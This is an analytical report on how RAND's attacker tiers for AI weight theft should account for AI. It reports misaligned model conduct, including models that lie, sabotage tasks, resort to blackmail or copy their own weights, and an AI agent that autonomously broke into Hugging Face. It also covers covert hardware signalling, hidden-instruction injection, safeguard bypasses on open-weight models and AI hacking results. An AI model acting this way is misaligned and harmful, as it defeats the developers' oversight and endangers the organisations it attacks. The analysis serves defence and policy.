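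The obligations also increase with each level. From the third level, staff would report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they would also give notice of travel, and at the fifth, accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. The designers call this the best feasible private approximation of government clearances, but frequent screening only partly makes up for weaker sources. A check of public records would probably miss a secret foreign payment, even if the laboratory repeated it every year.

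Even a fairly accurate check for compromised staff can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that five of 1,000 employees are compromised, and a check flags 80 percent of compromised employees and 5 percent of honest ones. It would flag four compromised employees and about 50 honest ones, so over 90 percent of those flagged would be innocent. Being flagged might justify a closer look, but it would be a poor reason to dismiss anyone.

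A laboratory might distrust everyone from certain countries because states can threaten relatives who live within their reach. American law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, and doing so would also be a poor security measure. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 employees are foreign nationals and their rate of compromise is three times that of the others. About 99 percent of them would still be honest, and roughly two of the five insiders would be citizens. Excluding all 300 would remove nearly a third of the staff and still leave those two insiders.

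Nationality is also a poor guide to many motives. According to RAND, Hanssen claimed to have spied purely for money, and Cuba recruited Montes because of her views on American policy in Central America. It would be fairer to apply the same checks to everyone with the same access, and to offer help to employees whose families come under pressure. But Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to screen people from outside the United States to an equivalent standard, since records differ between countries.

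Monitoring raises similar conflicts. The NIST guidance notes that disputes with co-workers and continuing disgruntlement sometimes precede insider crimes, so personnel records can be useful. It also warns that using these records may raise serious privacy concerns, and recommends involving lawyers. Thiergart and colleagues list privacy laws in California and Illinois as an open question for their monitoring plans.

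An employee who wants their laboratory to slow down or be more open has the beliefs that RAND expects a recruiter to exploit, but may also be raising a legitimate safety concern. If managers treat such views as a warning sign, staff may stop voicing them. Controls on actions, such as a rule that nobody can copy the weights by themselves, are less intrusive because they apply equally to all employees and don't require the laboratory to know what anyone believes.

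### AI models as insiders

Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as "a distinct form of insider threat". A model that does research in a lab has legitimate access to code and data, and it might sabotage the research or try to copy its own weights to another computer.

The draft standard has no measures specifically for misaligned models, though its designers expect later versions to deal with them more directly. They think defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against such models. For example, experiments that a model designs would run in confined environments, away from the enclaves that hold the weights. The draft also gives an unusual reason for shielding the computer racks, which is that an advanced model might be able to send secret messages by varying the electromagnetic signals its hardware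 gives off.

Pistillo and colleagues argue more broadly for treating models as insiders. Official definitions of insider risk usually require authorised access and actions that cause harm, intentionally or not. Models in sensitive government work now meet the first condition, since the US military runs them on classified networks. For the second, the authors cite experiments in which models lied, sabotaged tasks, resorted to blackmail or tried to copy themselves. They acknowledge that behaviour in artificial tests doesn't show that a model will act the same way in real use.

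Many insider programmes cover only "a person" or "personnel", so they may not apply to models. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in conditions that resemble its actual job, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if it got past both.

Calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people goes too far. A laboratory can run the same test on a model thousands of times, record everything it does and shut it down without a hearing, none of which it can do to an engineer. A model also fits badly into OC3, which describes an insider with much less skill than a professional gang. A model might have more skill than the gang, no budget of its own and enough copies running to match the headcount of an OC4 operation.

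Insider rates also work differently for AI models, because copies of a model do not fail independently. If each of 1,000 employees has an independent 0.5 percent chance of being compromised, about five will be. If a model has a 0.5 percent chance of being misaligned and the laboratory runs 1,000 copies, there will most likely be no problem, but if the model is misaligned, all 1,000 copies may share the same goal. A second copy is therefore a poor choice to approve the first copy's requests. A human or a model from a different developer would be better, though models trained on similar data might share some faults.

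Outsiders could also try to turn a model against its laboratory, much as they would recruit an employee, by hiding instructions in a document or code that the model will read. A message that works on one copy of the model will probably work on the others, whereas a recruiter has to persuade employees one at a time. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening, which would protect both the laboratory's models from hidden instructions and its training data.

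## Whether AI tools let low-budget attackers act like well-funded ones

Attackers outside a laboratory can also use AI models. RAND defined its tiers assuming that people do the skilled work, at roughly 2024 prices, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions in 2026 without adjusting them for AI. An OC2 operation has one capable person, several weeks and $10,000. If a model can do a hacker's work for about $10 an hour, $10,000 might buy work that used to require OC3's team of ten.

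### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. But the network is small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder ones with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

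The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI lab more than most test networks do. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building it and expected it to withstand attacks for some time. But in a post of 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run without human help, although the builders had not planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

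At $50 a run, $10,000 pays for 200 runs. If each run does as much work as a human expert would do in the 20 hours needed for The Last Ones, the total is 4,000 hours, or 500 eight-hour days. An OC3 gang working for six months puts in about 1,250 person-days, so one person on an OC2 budget would have two-fifths of the gang's labour. This estimate is rough. The $50 was the cost of the quickest run, and 200 attempts at one network are less useful than 500 days of varied work. But Zero Energy is harder than The Last Ones, so each run may have replaced more than 20 hours.

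The attack was also easier than a real one because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A laboratory with a competent security team would have 5 hours to notice the intruder. The result is therefore good evidence that AI can replace expert labour inside a network, but much weaker evidence that an attacker with $50 can steal from a laboratory.

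### Models that anyone can download

A low-budget attacker is unlikely to have GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, but can download an open-weight model. Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed models at hacking.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner level to work that usually takes over ten years' experience, and a smaller set of cyber ranges. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own evaluations. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI combined several cyber benchmarks into one index. Barry used that index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. The newest estimate comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published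 in December 2026.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for models released January to September 2025 | Several | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 and a half months |

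The estimates differ because they come from different tests, but none is longer than a year. A laboratory that takes a year to install a new defence should therefore expect low-budget attackers to have today's best hacking models before it finishes. The attackers will also have these models without working safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past that model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, but AISI, which has no such interest, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of its tasks.

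Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that Kimi took over a small company network with baseline protections in 3 of 10 runs when it started inside the network. When it started outside a stricter version of the network, it succeeded in 1 of 10 runs. It failed all 12 runs of the Zero Energy test. A successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, each success cost an average of about $140 from the inside and $420 from the outside.

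An OC1 amateur with $1,000 could pay for 23 such runs. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is 91 percent. A real company might notice the first failure and block the next 22, whereas AISI's ranges had no penalty for setting off alarms. Still, the calculation suggests that a lack of money no longer keeps amateurs out of a poorly monitored network.

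### The price of a working attack

Attackers also need ways into software, and one opportunity is the delay between a developer publishing the code for a security fix and users receiving the update. In Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes for the Firefox browser and up to 48 hours to write attacks. The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 per version.

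That equals an entire OC1 budget, but it excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on computing for their Firefox research, including building a realistic test environment. Spread over six versions, that is about $17,000 each, more than an OC2 operation has. An attacker who inherited the finished setup would pay only the marginal cost, so the cost to amateurs depends on whether somebody shares one. The team also spent around $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser without success, so the far higher prices brokers pay for Chrome attacks may still reflect real difficulty.

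In Anthropic's tests of the same kind of work, Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows. Anthropic writes that a shortage of people who can take software apart used to be the main bottleneck, and that it has "largely fallen away". RAND scores OC2 at 2 and OC3 at 4 for finding and exploiting individual zero-days. If a shortage of skilled people explained most of that difference, the OC2 score is probably too low now.

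### What investigators have seen

There is much less evidence from real attacks than from tests. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was increasing the "speed, scale, and sophistication" of threats, according to Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. That warning is too general to show whether low-budget attackers have begun to succeed against targets that used to require a gang.

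Basic security still seems to help. According to AISI, the NCSC has encouraged organisations to invest in it and in AI-based defences. Kimi's failure on Zero Energy suggests that a well-secured network can still keep out attackers who rely on open-weight models.

That may not last. Faisal reports that AISI thinks open-weight models are likely to match today's best closed ones during 2027. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience at once after the Zero Energy results. Good practice may also have to improve. RAND's SL1 includes installing updates within about two weeks, but GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox before the updates existed, so even a company that installed every update immediately would have been exposed.

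In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign whose operators used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of it, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. In August 2026 researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Espionage and attacks on governments are typical of states, so neither case shows a low-budget attacker using AI to match a well-funded one.

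The 80 to 90 percent figure still helps estimate how much a small team could do with AI. If people have to do 10 to 20 percent of an OC3 gang's 1,250 person-days, 125 to 250 person-days of human work remain. That would take a lone attacker at least six months, while an OC2 operation lasts several weeks. To fit the work into 30 days, AI would have to do about 97.6 percent of it, so the last few percentage points of automation matter more than the first 80. GPT-6.2 Astra needed no human help on the simulated networks, but a theft also involves choosing a target, getting a first foothold, and hiding and moving the stolen file.

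### What AI does not supply

| What an operation needs | How far AI can replace it |
|---|---|
| Finding flaws and turning them into attacks | Largely, though GLM-5.3 failed on Chrome |
| Patience through a long series of steps | Largely, at least where nobody is defending |
| Convincing messages in the victim's language | Largely |
| A recruited insider | A little; AI can write the approach, but a person still has to agree to help |
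| Someone inside the building | No |
| Protection from arrest, or power over a telephone network | No |

Of RAND's 38 attack vectors, seven require physical access and five rely on human intelligence. AI helps only slightly with most of these twelve. It helps even less, as a group, with the nine vectors that RAND considers infeasible for OC1 to OC3. Perhaps two of those nine, extracting a model's weights by querying it and planting backdoors in access control products, consist mainly of computer work. The others need resources such as a planted employee, specialist equipment near the target, or soldiers.

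AI should therefore narrow the gap between OC2 and OC3 more than the gap between OC3 and OC4. The main exception is the stock of zero-days, which is a large part of what separates a gang from a state, because a gang could hardly afford to buy 50. According to Axios, the Chinese company Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. A gang can download some of those models. If it could turn even 2 percent of that many flaws into working attacks, it would have 48, though many would be in software that its target doesn't use.

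AI also does little to change an attacker's willingness to take risks, which RAND's scores include. An amateur who could break into a laboratory with AI's help might still not try, for fear of going to prison.

### Whether the tiers move together

Richer attackers can use AI too, so it might make every tier more capable without narrowing the gaps between them. A state could give each of the 100 people in an OC4 operation better models and far more computing power than an amateur has.

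How much that advantage helps depends on what extra computing achieves. A study summarised in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measured the length of task, in human expert hours, that models complete with a 50% success rate. For models released since 2024, this length has doubled every 5.7 months. A lag of six to seven months is slightly more than one doubling, so the best open-weight model could complete tasks a little under half as long as the best closed model could. That difference is much smaller than the hundredfold gap between the OC2 and OC3 budgets.

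When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex retry failed tasks with 10 million tokens, the length of the tasks it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, equivalent to ten months of model progress at the recent pace. Those tokens would have cost only about $8.50 at the price AISI paid for Anthropic's Opus models, so anyone could afford them. Rich attackers keep a large advantage only if spending thousands of times more continues to improve results, and the study's figures don't show whether it does.

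AI tools could also narrow the gap between tiers by weakening the best-funded attackers, because defenders have the same tools. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If an intelligence agency had been keeping some of those flaws for its own attacks, it loses them as soon as users install the fixes. The researchers behind Epoch AI's most recent Firefox attacks also reported the flaw they used to Mozilla, which fixed it in the next release.

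Finding flaws is easier for defenders than deploying the fixes, which *a year to fix security*, a post on the developer's blog jyn.dev, calls "the hard remaining part". Nevo expects defenders to adopt AI more slowly than attackers because they have to evaluate tools, get approval and coordinate before installing anything on important systems. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, expect the same without sustained government support. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a run of critical disclosures in October 2026 that stretched incident responders, but sees the extra people and money going into repairs as a sign that the system works. Firefox and Chrome now both issue updates every week.

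AI laboratories are better placed than most defenders because a leading laboratory has its newest model before any attacker does. At $50 a run, it could attack a copy of its own network 1,000 times for $50,000 and fix the flaws it found. Open-weight models lag by a few months, so the laboratory has that long before outsiders can do the same cheaply. This advantage is limited because laboratories' software can run to billions of lines, according to Nevo, and an attacker may need only one missed flaw.

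The gap between tiers matters less to a laboratory than what the attackers in each tier can do. If AI made every tier equally more capable, the order of the tiers would stay the same, but SL2 protection designed for the OC2 attacker of 2024 might no longer stop the OC2 attacker of 2026. The pairing of security levels with tiers would then need revising, even if low-budget attackers never caught up with well-funded ones.

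### Three ways to repair the scale

RAND could have experts re-estimate the cost of each tier's operation every year and update its budget, so that "OC3" would keep its meaning as costs fell. But costs are falling so quickly that a yearly revision would often be out of date. In AISI's July tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. Lower ceilings would also misplace some attackers. If OC3's limit fell to $100,000, a gang with $1 million would move into OC4, though it still wouldn't have 100 people or a government's protection.

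Defining tiers by demonstrated capability would avoid prices altogether. OC3 could mean any attacker able to break into a certain test network, whether people or software did the work. This definition is closest to what a defender wants to know, but a good test may not last. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the Astra models beat it on their first try. Rosen and Covino warn that models outgrow benchmarks as fast as they improve and increasingly detect when they are being tested. A simulated network also can't measure bribery or physical break-ins, so the upper tiers would still need a description in words. Tests could instead be used to decide when to rescore a tier. RAND could agree to rescore OC2 whenever an open-weight model breaks into a given test network, much as Rosen and Covino want the US government to track observable indicators and tie them to set responses.

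The third repair keeps the tiers unchanged and records AI access separately, as in "OC2 with an open-weight model". The levels might be no AI, public models with safeguards, open-weight models, and the best closed models without safeguards. The top level is still hard to reach because, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. An attacker who stole such a model's weights would reach that level immediately. The label would need a date or a named model, because "open-weight" meant GLM-5.2 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro by December. It would also stop being useful at the bottom of the scale once every attacker had a capable model.

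An experiment could help decide how attacker tiers should account for AI. Lone professionals with $10,000 and teams of ten with far more money would attack the same defended network, some without AI, some with an open-weight model and some with an unrestricted closed one. If success rose steadily with spending regardless of the model, new budget figures would be enough. If it depended mostly on the model, AI access should be a separate trait in the tier definitions. If attackers with the same money and the same model got very different results, only a demonstration would show what an attacker can do.

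The Zero Energy results support recording which AI models an attacker can access, at least for now. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through, while GPT-6.2 Astra got through for $50, so the choice of model mattered far more than a few hundred dollars would have. Adding this trait to the attacker tiers would also be quick, and laboratories could still compare their plans with older ones.

The existing tests are too small to establish much more than that. The table gives the true success rates compatible with each result at 95 percent confidence, and the feasibility scores those rates would receive on RAND's scale.

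| Model and starting point | Successful runs | Compatible success rates | RAND scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | 4 or 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, small network, from inside | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 1 to 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, stricter version, from outside | 1 of 10 | Under 1% to 45% | 1 to 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0% to 26% | 1 or 2 |

About 100 runs would be enough to estimate a model's success rate to within ten percentage points. At $42 to $50 each, they would cost at most $5,000, if failed runs cost no more than successful ones. Human teams would cost far more, since one team of ten working for six months could use up OC3's $1 million budget. Testers would therefore probably have to try the models on complete attacks and the human teams on only a sample of the steps.

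## How far the tiers can be checked against real attacks

Testers can count how often a hired team or an AI model breaks into a practice network. Calibrating the tiers requires knowing what people, money and time went into each real attack and how often attacks of that size succeed, but very little of this information is public.

The public knows least about successful state operations. RAND points out that most top-level operations stay secret, so a count of detected ones would make advanced attacks look rarer and less feasible than they are. Companies also rarely publish the break-ins they stop, and calculating a success rate requires counts of both successful and failed attacks. The leaked American documents, for example, give a total of 231 operations in 2011 but not how many worked.

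When information about attack methods does become public, it often comes late. A 2017 RAND study, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, found that outsiders disclose a zero-day an average of 6.9 years after an exploit developer finds it. At that pace, outsiders would learn in about 2033 which flaws attackers were using in 2026. Some techniques take much longer to become public. American officials knew by the Second World War that electronic equipment gives off signals an eavesdropper can read, but the first unclassified paper on the subject appeared in 1985.

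Even a victim with excellent records may not know who attacked. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent carried out the whole attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible until OpenAI said it was one of theirs. Without that admission, investigators could have suspected anyone from a criminal with a downloaded model to an intelligence agency.

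Budgets are even harder to check. Investigators can sometimes recover an attacker's tools and work out how long the attacker was inside the network, but wages, bribes and abandoned attempts leave no trace on the victim's computers.

### No confirmed theft of weights

No theft of the kind RAND designed the tiers for has been publicly confirmed. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts from many countries, had found none as of December 2025, and none appears to have been confirmed since. The agent at Hugging Face reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts.

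*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins at Fireworks, which runs AI systems for more than 10,000 customers. The hackers took billing information, access credentials, datasets and "other AI-related data". The last category is broad, but Greig doesn't mention model weights. At least some of the models Fireworks runs are open-weight, so their weights are already publicly available.

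RAND counts one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. These were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither leak required a break-in. Meta had given the weights to approved researchers, and a copy ended up on a public forum. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had early access. Both cases are good evidence that a model can easily leak once outsiders have a copy, but they don't show what an attacker would need to get past a laboratory's defences.

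The lack of known thefts is only mildly reassuring. Suppose five leading laboratories have each gone three years without a known theft, or 15 laboratory-years in total. If every theft became public, the yearly risk for each laboratory would be below about 18 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If only half became public, the limit would rise to 36 percent. If one in ten did, the record would set no upper limit on the risk. One in ten isn't absurd, because a state that had copied a model would want to keep quiet about it and could run it on its own machines.

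Criminals may also have had little reason to try to steal model weights. Greig reports that Google's investigators have found gangs that hijack companies' paid access to AI models and resell it. Some victims have had over $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. A gang that can make money this way doesn't need to copy a terabyte of weights and rent the chips to run them. The absence of thefts by OC3 gangs could therefore be due to lack of interest as much as lack of ability.

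### What the expert scores are worth

Because there were so few cases, RAND based its success rates largely on its experts' judgment. Those experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower tiers.

The experts' agreement also depended on the subject. RAND reports that their responses varied relatively little on its four categories of ordinary digital security (15 vectors) but widely on physical access, human intelligence, supply chains and unusual access to data or networks (18 vectors). On the five AI-specific vectors, most experts agreed that the uncertainty was substantial.

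This matters most at the upper end of the scale. Of the nine vectors that score 1 for OC1 to OC3 but more for a higher tier, seven are in the categories where opinions varied widely. RAND's line between criminal gangs and states therefore depends heavily on scores that its experts disagreed about.

The experts agree more closely on scores for the lower tiers, which is some evidence that those scores are right, since many security staff deal with such attackers regularly. The evidence is weaker if the experts all learned from the same published cases.

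The 2026 study of algorithmic insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues relied on 20 participants, ten who attended the workshop and ten who sent in answers. It lists four participants with expertise in security engineering, three in human intelligence attacks and only one in supply chain attacks, although one of its main findings was that software supply chains pose a near-universal threat.

Participants' backgrounds seem to have affected their answers. Some from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether expensive physical measures, such as soundproofing, were necessary. Most with an intelligence background considered them essential against state attackers. Each group may know something the other doesn't, but the result depends partly on how many people from each the organisers invited.

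Converting the participants' yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale adds a different problem, because the share of experts who say yes is not the same as the chance that an attack succeeds. The table shows how much the two can differ if experts say yes when they think an attack is more likely than not to succeed, and if each point on the scale covers 20 percentage points of yes votes.

| What 20 experts believe about an attack | Yes votes | Score from the votes | Score on the 2024 scale |
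|---|---|---|---|
| All put its chance of success at 45% | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| All put it at 55% | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| Half put it at 10% and half at 90% | 10 | 3 | 3 |

A small change in what everyone believes can move the converted score from one end of the scale to the other. The real participants may have used a different cut-off, but the score would still jump at whatever cut-off they used.

A group of 20 experts is also small. If ten of them say yes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all similar experts who would say yes is 27 to 73 percent, which corresponds to a score of 2, 3 or 4. If only ten experts rate an attack and five say yes, the interval is 19 to 81 percent, which overlaps the ranges for all five scores.

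Readers can't easily check the study's results. One chapter describes yes-or-no ratings and another describes ratings from 1 to 5, perhaps because the team used both at different stages. The text cites an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about keeping research teams' secrets separate. Yes-or-no ratings are still useful for deciding whether a laboratory should worry about an attack at all, but they are too crude to establish that an OC3 operation succeeds half the time, or that it succeeds more often against insights than against weights.

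### Four intrusions on the scale

Another check is to take well-documented intrusions and see whether the attackers' people, time, skill and access all point to the same tier. Four cases cover most of the scale:

- Lapsus$ was a loose group, with several teenage members, that broke into Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and other companies in 2021 and 2022.
- In the SolarWinds operation, attackers hid a backdoor in an update to widely used network software. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.
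- Stuxnet was a program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, which have not confirmed it.
- The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 was the work of an AI agent.

| | Lapsus$ | SolarWinds | Stuxnet | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | A small group (OC3) | More than 1,000 engineers, by Microsoft's estimate (OC5) | Five to ten core developers, by Symantec's estimate, plus others (OC3 or higher) | Nobody at the keyboard (no tier) |
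| Time | Often days or weeks per target (OC1 or OC2) | Over a year (OC4 or OC5) | Several years (OC5) | A weekend (OC1) |
| Skill | Deception, bribes and stolen logins (OC2 or OC3) | A tampered update that reached about 18,000 customers (OC4 or OC5) | Four zero-days and expert knowledge of centrifuges (OC5) | Two routes to running code, then movement through the internal network (OC2 or OC3) |
| Access | Bought or tricked out of employees and contractors | Through a trusted supplier | A way onto a network with no internet connection | Through a malicious dataset |
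| Best fit | OC3 | OC5 as a whole, less per victim | OC5 | Unclear |

The traits agree best for Stuxnet and worst for the AI agent. The placements are also less certain than the table makes them look.

Lapsus$ shows how checking the tiers against real attacks can become circular. British police arrested seven people aged 16 to 21 in connection with the group, and much of what it did required persistence more than technical skill. But one member reportedly offered telephone company employees up to $20,000 a week for inside help, twice an OC2 operation's whole budget. RAND scores bribery at 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3. The group's success suggests that the OC2 score is too low if Lapsus$ belongs in that tier, but fits the table if it belongs in OC3. To test the scores, an analyst has to choose the tier from the attackers' people, money and time before considering the result, because moving a group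 to a higher tier when it succeeds would hide any score that is too low.

The SolarWinds attack is hard to place in a tier because it is unclear what counts as one operation. Microsoft's president estimated that more than 1,000 engineers worked on it, which matches OC5's headcount, though Microsoft was itself a victim and had a reason to favor a high figure, since losing to a larger team is less embarrassing. The attackers broke into about 100 companies and nine US government agencies. An equal split gives about nine engineers per victim, roughly an OC3 team, using a tool that a much larger team had built. RAND's definitions don't make clear whether a laboratory among those victims would have faced an OC5 operation or something much smaller.

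Estimates of Stuxnet's size depend on which parts of the operation they include. The security company Symantec studied the code and estimated that five to ten core developers could have written it in about six months. That almost exactly matches RAND's description of an OC3 gang. The estimate left out managers, testers, the spies who learned how the plant worked, and whoever got the program inside. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported a total cost of $1 billion to $2 billion, which outsiders can't verify. If it is right, the operation cost at least a thousand times OC3's maximum budget.

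Stuxnet also fits RAND's view that only OC5 operations are likely to get into an isolated network, but one case can't establish that. RAND gives OC4 operations a 30 percent chance of success and OC5 operations a range centered on 70 percent, so at that midpoint an OC5 operation is only about 2.3 times as likely to succeed. The task was also different, because Stuxnet's makers had to get a small program into the network, whereas someone stealing weights has to get a very large file out.

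The Hugging Face intrusion fits the scale worst. Axios reports that the agent carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. If a person took one minute over each of the 17,000 recorded events, the work would fill about 35 eight-hour days. The intrusion's duration matches OC1, but the amount of work involved matches at least OC2. One of the models involved was also unreleased, and no OC2 attacker would have had it.

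The Fireworks break-ins are easier to assign to a tier, but only because Greig reports that a well-known, financially motivated criminal group carried out the first. Such a group matches OC3's list of typical actors, but this judgement rests on reputation, since the number of attackers and their budget are unknown. In the second break-in, the attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud supplier, a route that either a gang or a state might have used.

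### A forecast about copying models

RAND's 2024 score for model distillation has since had something close to a real test. In this attack, someone puts a large number of questions to another company's model and trains a new model on the answers. RAND scored it 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 for the five tiers, which gives an OC3 or OC4 operation a 20 to 40 percent chance of success and an OC5 operation 40 to 60 percent. RAND marked the score as one of several that could change very rapidly.

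On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published an advisory on what the NSA calls "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" by companies based in China. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies believe these firms have extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the agencies listed the models each firm targeted and described how the firms disguised their requests.

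The accusers have a stake in this, since the American government and American AI companies are both competing with China. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called a similar White House accusation in April 2026 "pure slander". Still, the agencies' account is detailed, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each reported distillation attacks in February.

The technique matches the one RAND described, but it's less clear that the result does. Two summaries of the April memo seem to conflict. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the resulting models appear to match American capabilities at a fraction of the cost. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), they do not replicate the full capabilities. Both could be true if a copy does well on the tests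 people use to compare models and worse on other work.

Under RAND's definition, an attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights. Distillation produces a new model with different weights, but RAND includes it because the attacker may end up with a "functional equivalent" of the original. RAND doesn't specify how close the copy has to be, so a model with 80 percent of the original's abilities could count as a success or a failure.

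Lawfare treats distillation and model extraction as two names for the same attack, but RAND scores them separately. Extraction recovers the original weights, and RAND scores it 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3. Researchers have used it to recover a small part of some OpenAI models' weights. The September advisory is evidence about distillation, so it doesn't justify raising the extraction scores.

The six firms are also hard to place in a tier. At an illustrative $20 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $200,000, which an OC3 gang could afford. Training a competitive model on the answers takes far more money, along with chips and engineers that a gang is unlikely to have. The firms already have these because they build models. They resemble OC4 in size, but an ordinary intelligence operation might have no use for the answers.

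Even if all six firms fully succeeded, RAND's score of 2 could still be right. That score means a 20 to 40 percent chance of success, so six successes would be expected from about 15 to 30 attempts, and nobody has published the number of attempts. But it seems unlikely that so many companies with the means to use the answers tried and failed. The score was probably too low for attackers who already build advanced models, at least if a partial copy counts as success. It may still be about right for a gang that has to start from nothing.

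The distillation campaigns are also a problem for RAND's benchmarks. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillation gets around companies' defences against weight theft, because the attacker never needs access to the weights. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a limit on how many answers a customer can get with the same login. But according to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of 667 each. A limit low enough to stop that would also stop many honest customers. Google's example involved only 100,000 queries in total.

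### Better sources of evidence

Red teams, testers hired to attack a system, could supply the success rates that real cases don't. RAND already recommends them at SL3, where an elite outside team gets substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. A team used to calibrate a tier should get less help, with only the people, money and time in the tier's definition. It should also attack ordinary technology companies that have agreed to take part, because RAND assumed that kind of target when it set its scores.

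As with the AI models, measuring a success rate fairly precisely would take about 100 tests. If each test used the tier's full budget, the tests would cost $100,000 for OC1, $1 million for OC2, $100 million for OC3, $1 billion for OC4 and $100 billion for OC5. A research funder could therefore calibrate the bottom two tiers fairly cheaply, though the testers' wages might add a lot to the cost. For OC3, ten tests costing $10 million in total would be enough to distinguish a score of 1 from a 5, but not a 3 from a 4.

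Red teams can't lawfully threaten an employee's family or burgle a data centre. They also don't risk prison, so their results would measure only what attackers can do, while RAND's scores combine that with whether attackers would dare to do it.

For the upper tiers, declassified files are probably the only source that could include an operation's staff, budget and failures. A historian who found the records of 50 state operations from the 1990s could calculate a success rate, but it would apply to the computers and defences of that decade. Agencies also choose what to release, and they may release their successes more readily than their failures.

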